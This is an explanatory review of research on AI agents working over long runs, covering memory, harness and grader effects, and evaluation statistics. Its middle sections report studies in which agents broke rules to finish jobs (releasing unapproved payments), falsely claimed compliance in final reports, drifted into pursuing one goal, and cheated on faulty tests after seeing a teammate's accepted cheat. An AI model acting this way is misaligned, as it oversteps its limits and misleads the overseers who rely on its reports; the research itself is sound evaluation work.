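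Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* that experience mainly saves research agents time. They tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. The agents had 30 minutes per problem and could submit many solutions. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, and the other started each problem without them.

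A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents' best solutions scored an average of 24.0 points higher on a 100-point scale when the agents kept their state than when they didn't. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with kept state. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly lower on average with it than without it.

Qin and colleagues also averaged each agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes, counting it as zero until the first valid solution. By this measure, kept state helped all five agents, with gains ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. A faster start could explain most of Kimi's gain. With kept state, it found its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner, and having a 70-point solution that much earlier adds about 21 points to the average.

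The smaller gains are less certain, because the researchers ran most comparisons only once. When they repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in this measure varied by up to 7.14 points. That is more than the reported gains for that model (6.1 points) and GPT-5.4 (3.0), and almost as much as the gain for Opus 5 (7.5). The evidence that the early lead fades is stronger, since all five agents were ahead at the halfway point and only two were at the end.

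The researchers also tested whether the lessons themselves helped by giving agents relevant notes from earlier problems, notes shuffled between problems, or no notes. Relevant notes changed how the agents started and searched, but didn't consistently improve the final result. Agents may have less to gain from experience when they can find a good solution without it in half an hour.

### Thirty playthroughs of a board game

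Agents have more to learn in Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models play the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times in a row, with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch told them that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes.

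Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. That human score comes from one person's recollection, and Epoch guesses that a new player would complete between zero and eight objectives. The best models had improved at the game over the previous year, but only because they started with higher scores.

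The models often went after objectives without first dealing with nearby threats, and they failed to fix this basic tactical mistake. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage and can play about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round and lasted about 7.7 rounds, often because of this mistake.

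The models also experimented little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of one of 32 basic types, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. In the playthroughs meant for practice, every model used its most-used type at least half the time, and some used only one type. A player who never tries another type can't learn that it is better, however good the notes are.

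Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with an experienced player's advice. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which suggested that they had trouble using good advice as well as finding it. Epoch has since replaced the guide with one that has more specific, step-by-step instructions, and scores rose by more than they did with the first guide. The models can therefore follow a good plan for this game better than the first result suggested, though they didn't come up with one themselves.

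Epoch used a simple harness. Informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference, but a better set-up might exist. The models are also about a generation behind the strongest ones of December 2026.

### Why memory helps in some tests and hurts in others

*SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models in two harnesses over 346 rounds of tasks, and every memory set-up beat having no memory in the same harness. Asawa and colleagues instead compared dedicated memory systems with simply keeping the conversation, and found that the memory systems did worse. Both results can hold, because notes can be much better than nothing and still lose information that the full history contains. Even in *SCLATE*, adding another memory system to the one built into the harness lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

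The type of lesson probably matters too. In *SCLATE*, earlier sessions contained procedural rules that the agent could look up and reuse. In Earthborne Rangers, nobody states the winning strategy, so the agent has to work it out from its own results before it has a useful lesson to remember.

Memory of earlier tasks can hurt a model's performance when the correct method has changed. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where a method from earlier tasks was either still valid or out of date. The models succeeded 97% to 100% of the time when the method was still valid. When it was out of date, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The share of runs in which they looked up the current method fell from 4% to zero, so more practice seems to have made them less likely to check.

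Deleting the old experience isn't a general solution, because some tasks depend on it. When a task referred back to information from an earlier request, such as who was on a review panel, agents without that request succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time. Saving notes instead of the whole conversation doesn't remove the problem either, since 60% to 73% of the agents' memory files recorded the outdated detail. Xu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off within single tasks, where a reset seemed to help after bad work and hurt after good work.

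A memory test can also fail to test memory. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), the agent prime-agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, had a shared store for lessons that later sessions could read. But by default it saved lessons only for the current session, and some of its memory tools failed to load. It saved nothing to the shared store in 600 sessions, so each new session began with a message that there were no saved entries. A low gain in that case is very little evidence of whether the model could have used a lesson.

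Even when an agent's memory works, one pass through a series of tasks has the same weakness as a single attempt at one task. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated two methods in which agents build up a written memory as they work, repeating the whole series several times and shuffling the tasks. Results varied between runs even without a memory, and the memory could amplify the variation, presumably because a lucky or unlucky early task affects the notes that the agent uses later.

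The improvement also depended heavily on the order of the tasks. Earlier studies had often used a benchmark's default order, which can introduce skills in a helpful sequence. Real work doesn't usually arrive in that order, so an agent that improved steadily in such a study might not improve in an office.

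## Does a model's conduct change over a long run?

An agent can complete its task and still behave badly, for example by paying an invoice that nobody has approved. On a static benchmark, most models would presumably answer that this is unacceptable. Yet in many test runs, agents broke rules against such behavior shortly after reading them, more often when they were under pressure from the harness to finish. In other tests, agents stopped balancing two goals and pursued only one, or began cheating after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

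The number of turns seems to matter less than what is in the agent's context, such as an instruction to keep going or a record of earlier misconduct. Models also differ widely. GLM 5.3 almost never broke a rule in one of these studies, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in another.

### Jobs that can't be finished within the rules

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in seven simulated organizations, including a payments company, a health system and a university. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over an ordinary job and leaves. To finish the whole job, the agent would have to break a rule against touching a protected item, such as a payment that lacks an approval or records under a legal hold. It can either do part of the work and report why it stopped, or break the rule and finish.

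A program counts a violation if the tool logs or the final records show a change to the protected item. It ignores the agent's reasoning and its final report.

In one version of each scenario, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. In another, the user states the same rule in the instruction. The researchers ran every task in these two versions with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the prompt included an instruction not to leave the job unfinished, and the harness sent the agent back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Each re-prompt included a notice that it didn't come from the user, so it gave the agent no new permission.

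The researchers tested 12 open models. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation for six of them and the average for all 12.

| Model | Rule in document, no persistence | Rule in document, persistence | Rule from user, no persistence | Rule from user, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9 | 89.7 | 12.9 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 6.2 | 13.9 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
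| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 32.2 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The average combines two distinct groups of models. Without persistence, six models broke the document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%. For the first group, the position of the rule mattered more than persistence did. The study included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of December 2026 would behave.

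In one scenario, a research grant payment needed two signatures but had only one. Gemma 4 12B first stopped and reported the missing signature, then released the payment after the second re-prompt. When the user had stated the two-signature rule, the model still hadn't released the payment after six re-prompts.

When the agents broke a rule, it was rarely because they had missed it. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read a sample of 98 such runs and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. A quiz about the rule would probably not have predicted these violations.

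### What the pressure to continue adds

The same model did each task with and without persistence, so the study has a matched no-pressure control. It has no single-turn control, in which the model would decide the same case in one reply.

Each task ran only once per condition, so some differences must come from ordinary variation between runs. In 439 pairs of runs, the model broke the rule only with persistence. The published rates imply that the reverse happened in only about 80, so chance can't explain most of the increase.

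Half of the 439 violations came before any re-prompt, so the opening instructions had an effect of their own. In another test, Lee and colleagues sent only the automated notice whenever the agent stopped, without telling it to continue. Violations changed significantly in just one of 24 comparisons. They conclude that the instruction to continue matters more than the extra turn.

However, the notice alone hardly made the agents do more work. The median run had 24 tool calls with the notice alone, 22 without persistence, and 41 with persistence. An agent that works longer has more opportunities to break a rule, and this test doesn't exclude that as part of the cause.

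Agents also often hid what they had done. In 60 of 178 sampled violations, the final report falsely stated that the agent had complied.

### From two goals to one

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked for a different change, in which an agent starts by balancing its goals and later pushes one of them without limit. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are both now old, in ten runs of 100 steps for each of these simulations:

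- keeping one bodily measure near a target
- keeping two independent measures near their targets
- harvesting a crop that regrows more slowly when less of it remains
- collecting two resources, each worth less the more the agent already has

Both models mostly succeeded with one measure but often failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both measures near their targets for the first few steps, then began to consume too much of the second resource. It later raised its consumption by five units at almost every step, reaching 325 on step 99. By then the second measure was 10,984 above its target of 100, while the first was six below its target.

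Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in a similar way when it had ten units per step to divide between two resources. It began with splits such as 3 and 7, but from step 11 it put everything into the first resource, and it finished with 1,076 of the first and 154 of the second. It did better when told in the prompt that balance was beneficial, though some runs still collapsed.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, doesn't give failure rates. It explains that failures start at different steps and can favor either goal, so an average would hide them. This is a good reason not to average the runs, but one could still count how many of the ten collapsed. Some runs went well to the end, so the failure isn't inevitable.

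Pihlakas and colleagues also report that models usually don't recover once their behavior changes. This is partly due to the simulation, because an agent can't consume a negative amount and can only wait after a large overshoot. But GPT-4o mini kept consuming when it could have stopped.

### Does lost context explain the change?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models didn't simply lose track of the conversation. The context window was far from full, and the models handled 100 steps well when they had only one measure to control. The failures also followed recognizable patterns. Every turn showed the current levels, so a model could choose sensibly without remembering its earlier actions.

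This evidence makes a simple memory failure unlikely, but it doesn't exclude every effect of a growing context. A model can use its instructions poorly long before its context window is full, as in Şenol's experiment, where accuracy collapsed within twenty turns. The test with one measure shows that 100 steps alone aren't enough to cause the failure, but two measures also give the model more to track.

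Some of the published examples don't fit the idea of a long decline either. One run had collapsed by step 6 and Claude's run by step 11, so a long context is unlikely to be the cause. The collapses also came too early to show that the models had been balancing their goals on purpose, since an even split is an obvious first guess.

A better control would be to show the model the levels from step 60 in a new conversation and compare its choice with the one it made in the run. The study did not include this single-turn control.

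*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length more directly on four models, including the two in *BioBlue*. Agents managing a stock portfolio had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to their main goal of low emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents failed to return to the main goal, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted.

The researchers then replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure, so the content of the history mattered more than its length. Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying their earlier actions, which would resemble self-conditioning. They also replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. But an agent that copies random strings can't trade, so it gets a high drift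 score without adopting another goal. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

A later version of *BioBlue* also favors imitation of recent actions as the explanation, but it does not establish why the collapse happened only when the models had more than one goal.

### Newer models can inherit the problem

Newer models keep to their assigned goal much better when they start with a clean history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize profit and sent them messages arguing for environmental goals instead. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

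The researchers then had the same models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, but in a harder test where the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. In a simulated emergency room, however, most models recovered well.

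Each model also did the task without the inherited history, which is a useful control. But the new agent inherited GPT-4o mini's stocks as well as its transcript. In the test with a change of goal, many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. Part of the measured drift was therefore a failure to undo GPT-4o mini's investments, rather than a change in the new agent's own goal.

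### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Teammates can also affect an agent's conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments had 20,111 agents in total, most running on gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

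Agents in teams of 4 or 16 could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with an automatic label showing whether each submission had been accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures don't prove that the agents influenced each other. Teammates work on the same problem, and some problems may be easier to cheat on, so several agents could cheat independently. Agents that come across cheating may also have already been looking for a way to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about a real case.

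For later experiments, Vaid therefore wrote the record in advance, using code from an agent that had cheated, and changed one feature at a time. Most conditions used the same 14 problems with six agents on each. Vaid chose what each agent saw, so an agent's own inclination to cheat couldn't affect what it was shown. Vaid also fixed the sample size, main outcome and comparisons before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

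The later experiments also showed that the jump from 7% to 94% combines two effects. In the teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was removed.

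A cleaner comparison keeps the sentence the same and changes only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 9 | 17 |
| 1 | 96 | 86 | 58 |
| 3 | 100 | 94 | 68 |

One accepted cheat made a large difference in all three models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

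### Permission or a worked example?

An accepted cheat might encourage other agents to cheat because it appears to be allowed, or because it shows them how to do it. The experiments support both explanations. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in one added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

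When the record presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. An agent working alone could therefore keep cheating if the harness accepts one of its shortcuts early in a run.

The effect can also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

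In networks of 256 agents with no "accepted" labels, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early ones. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labeled "accepted" in the record.

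These experiments have a matched control without exposure to cheating, but the main models worked with tools over several turns in every condition. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, gave only single replies and also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, so the effect does not require a loop. A single question could reveal it if the prompt included a record of the accepted cheat, but an ordinary question about cheating would not.

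### Artificial tasks, pushy prompts and strict graders

Lee and colleagues and Vaid both set tasks that agents couldn't complete honestly. Most real work can be done honestly, so their violation rates probably overstate how often agents break rules in everyday use. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. Agents also cheat in less contrived settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. There was no comparison group, so the article can't show how many would have cheated alone.

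An agent told not to leave a job unfinished may break a rule because it is following that instruction. This may explain part of the increase in rule-breaking with persistence, but not the 32.2% of runs in which agents broke document rules without the instruction. Instructions to keep working are also common in practice, and the harness that Lee and colleagues used includes them by default.

Graders can also count honest mistakes as violations. In 37 of the 178 sampled violations, the agent changed the protected item by mistake or while running what it meant as a test. The damage was real, but these cases are weak evidence that the agent was willing to break a rule. Removing a similar share, about a fifth, of the added violations would still leave most of the increase. The opposite error is possible too, because a model can keep a rule by doing very little. Without persistence, gpt-oss-20b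 used no work tool in 19.1% of the runs with a document rule.

In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that Vaid's program flagged as cheats were really cheats. After a revision, at least 99.4% were in the next six experiments. In nearly all the experiments, language models that weren't told the condition checked every flagged submission, and they counted code as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the tests. The checks were the same whether or not the record contained an accepted cheat, so grading errors are unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one between 44% and 96%.

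## Are these failures the model's or the test's, and do static scores still predict them?

When an agent fails in a loop, the fault may lie with the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. Changing only the harness has moved some scores by more than 10 points, and on one public leaderboard the way the grader worked caused a 13-point gap between two agents. A tester can often find the cause by rerunning the same tasks with one condition changed.

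Static scores predict loop scores fairly well when the models range from weak to strong, but they are much worse at predicting which of the leading models will do best in a particular loop. Scores in one loop can also be poor predictors of scores in another, so the static format isn't always the cause of a poor prediction.

### What surrounds the model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that two agents may score differently for reasons that have little to do with their models, such as the prompts they are given. BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools, gives the model about 200 words that only specify the output format. The general-purpose harness smolagents uses about 2,000 words, including worked examples and a planning procedure, and this extra help may raise a model's score.

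Memory is another reason. When a run outgrows the model's context window, one harness deletes the oldest messages and another searches them for relevant facts. The same model may finish a long task in the second harness but fail in the first because an important fact was deleted.

Tool design matters because companies' interfaces accept different tool definitions, so a tester may have to rewrite a tool before another company's model can use it. The parser also matters, because a strict one rejects a whole call over a stray comma, while a lenient one fixes the call and continues.

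Depending on the retry rules, the same missing brackets can lead to a win, a draw or a loss, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma example. A low cap can end a productive run, and a slow server can make a good move arrive late. Correct answers can also change. BrowseComp tests agents on the live web, and other researchers who saved copies of its sources found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.

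Zhu and colleagues propose that researchers compare models in one fixed harness, the way engineers compare wing shapes in the same wind tunnel. Companies could still build whatever harness they like for their products. Zhu and colleagues explain how these effects arise but mostly don't measure them.

### How much difference does the harness make?

In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models across ten games on Game Arena, a platform where models play chess, poker and other games against each other. They used Elo, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% against the weaker player. When they reran eight of the models in a new harness after the first release, all eight ratings rose, by between 21 and 101 points.

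Ratings can also change because new opponents arrive, but the ratings of 15 other models that kept the same set-up moved by only −27 to +19 points. The order also changed more when the harness did. Among the 15 unchanged models, 2 of 105 pairs swapped places, compared with 34 of 253 pairs among all 23 models from the first release.

The effect also appears outside games. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks such as packing a lunch box, switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points.

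A fixed harness makes a comparison easier to repeat, but it may favor some models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing with only one would have favored one company's models. Using at least two harnesses would show whether a ranking depends on the harness.

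Kapoor and colleagues also had a language model search the logs of three benchmarks for outside obstacles, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Agents met at least one obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Obstacles may have caused a smaller share of the failures, because an agent may get around a missing file and then fail for another reason. All of these models are now old, but a newer model would still have to deal with a crashing browser.

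### Broken tasks and silent graders

Some benchmark tasks are themselves faulty. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software settings. They ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed.

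BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions required chemical formulas in a code called SMILES, but the grader searched for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

Five models running BenchGuard together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had independently identified in 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The audit cost less than $15. The study didn't measure how many of BenchGuard's other warnings were false alarms, so an expert still has to check them.

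A task that no agent can solve lowers every model's score, so it distorts the failure rate more than the ranking. A faulty grader can distort the ranking too. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found an example on the leaderboard that Kapoor's team runs. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one built for the benchmark.

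τ-bench grades a conversation only after it formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending. The grader therefore scored only 51% of its runs, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. For the specialized agent, the grader scored 98%.

Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded runs. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the general-purpose agent's average rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Part of this gain is weak evidence of ability, because some tasks count as passed whenever the agent leaves the database unchanged. But on tasks that require a change, the score still rose from 28% to 33%. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning.

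Static tests are less exposed to errors like this, because their grading rarely depends on what the model did before it answered.

The scoring rule can also change the result even when nothing in the test is broken. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini, acting as a judge, passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's own scoring had failed. In *EverydayBench* (2026), 53.9% of runs passed when the cutoff was 75% of the available points, 31.7% at 85%, and 7.4% at 95%. The ranking was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.87 even between the two stricter cutoffs (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

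### What a pass or fail leaves out

Two agents can get the same score from very different runs. In one test from *Embodied First Exam*, all eight agents failed to prepare a complete lunch box. The three strongest packed three or four foods each, another packed two, and the other four packed none. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero both when it declines to answer and when it leaks a user's credit card details.

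A single pass rate also doesn't show which successes an agent could repeat. On the harder version of *DetourBench* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents that search for information step by step, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 38% of single attempts but passed all three attempts on only 8% of problems. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell less between the two measures, which means it tended to pass or fail the same problems each time.

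### Changing one condition at a time

The same benchmark shows how to attribute a failure. Agents attempted 40 problems in two versions that had the same pages, links and correct answers. One useful page showed the data as it stood at a particular time. The opening text of the easier version named that page in one sentence. For the harder version, the researchers removed that sentence but kept the link.

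Agents passed 32 of the 40 problems more than 70% of the time with the sentence, but only 13 without it. Nothing else changed, so the agents' main difficulty in those problems was finding or choosing the page, not using it. This is a failure of the models, but it depends on whether the tester includes the sentence.

Reading the logs is less reliable. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three main model judges tried to identify the step that caused each failure. All three agreed on only 3 of 57 runs, some of which were decoys. Two human annotators agreed on 15 of 30.

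Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five parts of an agent's set-up on four scientific tasks. The agents had to find and use specialized models, for example to estimate the distances of galaxies from images. The researchers tested every combination of settings, using three sizes of Qwen3.5, and collected more than 18,000 runs.

The information in the prompt had the largest effect, ahead of model size and the time limit. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Changing one condition shows its effect only under the other settings used, so a tester who raised the time limit but gave too little information might wrongly conclude that time didn't matter.

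### A design with five conditions

The following example, with made-up scores, shows how this could work for the failures in earlier sections. In each of 100 warehouse tasks, an agent records about 20 deliveries and sales, then orders new stock. The tester scores only the final order, so the measure is the same in every condition.

| Condition | What the model faces | Correct orders |
|---|---|---|
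| Single answer | One message with the correct stock records and a request for the order | 92% |
| Corrected history | The full loop, but the harness fixes each mistake in both the records and the transcript | 86% |
| Ordinary loop | The full loop, with mistakes left in place and a cap of 30 turns | 61% |
| Larger budget | The ordinary loop with a cap of 90 turns | 64% |
| Live clock | The ordinary loop, but sales continue while the model replies | 48% |

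The 6-point drop from the single answer to the corrected history comes from working through a long loop and operating its tools. The 25-point drop from the corrected history to the ordinary loop comes from the agent's earlier mistakes, including the wrong numbers left in the records and any self-conditioning. A corrected transcript also works as a set of good examples, which may account for part of the 25-point drop.

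The harness has to correct the records as well as the transcript. Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when the transcript showed the right value but the records still contained the wrong one.

The last two conditions each differ from the ordinary loop in one way. The larger budget raises the score by only 3 points, so few of the failures come from running out of turns. The live clock lowers the score by 13 points, which is the effect of delay on this particular server. In this example, most of the loss comes from mistakes that carry forward, which a faster server would not prevent.

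The tester should then repeat the corrected and ordinary loops in a second harness. If the 25-point drop remains, it is probably a property of the model. If it disappears, something in the first harness was making the model's mistakes hard to notice or repair. To make such comparisons possible, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the full harness settings and the versions, budget, number of steps and outcome of every run.

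### How many repeats does a 10-point gap need?

In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for about 54% of the variation in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt. A 10-point gap based on one run of each task may therefore be due to chance.

Let pᵢ be the agent's success rate on task i, and let w be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the tasks. If the tester runs T tasks R times each in two conditions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about

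√(2w / (T × R))

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. To meet it, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, so a gap of 10 points requires a standard error of no more than about 3.6 points. In the worst case, every task has a 50% chance of success and w is 0.25. T × R must then be about 390, which means four runs of each task in each condition with 100 tasks, or 20 runs with 20 tasks.

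The warehouse design makes four comparisons, each of which could produce a false finding by chance. Dividing the 5% allowance for false findings among them raises the requirement to six runs of each task, or 3,000 runs across the five conditions. GPT-6 Astra cost about a dollar per run in ShellBench, and at that rate the whole design would cost roughly $3,000.

Many agents vary less than this. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 every time, 35 some of the time, and 83 never. Its w was about 0.05, so a single run of 100 tasks in each condition would be enough. But a tester can't estimate w from one run per task, so two or three runs are a sensible minimum.

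More runs don't make up for too few tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs from variation between tasks for this reason. Suppose an agent is tested on 100 tasks, and adding a live clock makes it always fail 20 that it used to pass and always pass 10 that it used to fail. Repeating those tasks would give the same 10-point gap every time, but a different set of 100 might not. The tester would need about 230 tasks to be equally confident that the gap applies to similar tasks in general.

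### The case that static scores are enough

Loop tests would be less necessary if static scores predicted their results. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Other analyses also find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number for each model closely matches its scores on 39 benchmarks. A second, smaller pattern remains, which, as the title suggests, relates to Claude models.

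These collections include loop tests as well as static ones. METR Time Horizons, for example, measures the length of software tasks that agents can complete. The median correlations don't separate the two kinds of test, so 0.73 isn't the correlation between static and loop scores, but it supports the general point that a much stronger model is likely to be better at both.

The models also span a long period, which raises the correlations. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, and that this partly explains high correlations on tests where current models disagree.

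### Why the prediction fails near the top

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose that a model's score on any test is its general ability plus a part specific to that test, which includes both special skills and luck. If the specific parts are unrelated and vary equally on the two tests, the correlation between the scores is

r = (variance of ability) / (variance of ability + variance of the specific part)

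Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and the specific part has a standard deviation of 6 points. Then r = 400 / (400 + 36), or 0.92. Among the few leading models, ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The specific part still has a standard deviation of 6 points, so r = 9 / (9 + 36), or 0.20.

If the scores follow bell curves, the static test would put two randomly chosen models in the same order as the loop about 87% of the time. For two of the leading models, which are the ones people usually compare when choosing, the figure would fall to about 56%, barely better than chance.

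Game Arena's own ratings have a similar pattern. After 147,015 games, Plomecka and colleagues could statistically separate 691 of the 741 possible pairs of models, but only 11 of the 38 pairs that were next to each other in the ranking.

### When loops disagree with each other

In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each ran a simulated football club for 20 seasons, with 340 to 400 decision points. They traded players, negotiated contracts and chose investments. The score combined trophies with the value of the club. Each model played three times in different starting worlds against the same kinds of scripted opponents.

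The models' ranking did not follow price or size. Claude Fable 5 came first with an average of 90.9, followed by the open model Kimi K2.6 with 88.5. GPT-5.6 Terra finished just ahead of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 4.8 came twelfth with 75.0. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

This is only indirect evidence about static tests, because the researchers didn't compare the football scores with static ones. Some of the surprising order may also be due to chance, since Terra led Sol by only 0.3 points and four models' scores differed by more than 20 points between worlds. The extremes were less surprising. A static test might well have predicted that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 would come last, which it did by more than 30 points.

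Even scores from early in a run predicted final scores poorly. In one of the three worlds, the rank correlation between scores after 5 seasons and final scores was 0.19. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after 5 and 10 seasons but finished twelfth. By season 15, the correlation had risen to 0.78.

Wang and colleagues also put all 15 models in one league, where they competed for the same players. Fable 5 won again, but Kimi K2.6 fell from second to ninth and MiniMax M3 rose from fourteenth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two sets of results works out to about 0.58. The two versions of the game correlated less than a typical pair of Epoch's benchmarks, although the league ran only once and its models were closer in age than Epoch's.

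Model rankings in chess and poker match even less closely. In the earlier Game Arena tests by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess but lost money overall at poker. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth in chess. For nine models with published ratings in both games, the rank correlation is only about 0.1. Each model played about 180,000 hands of poker, so luck can't explain much of the mismatch.

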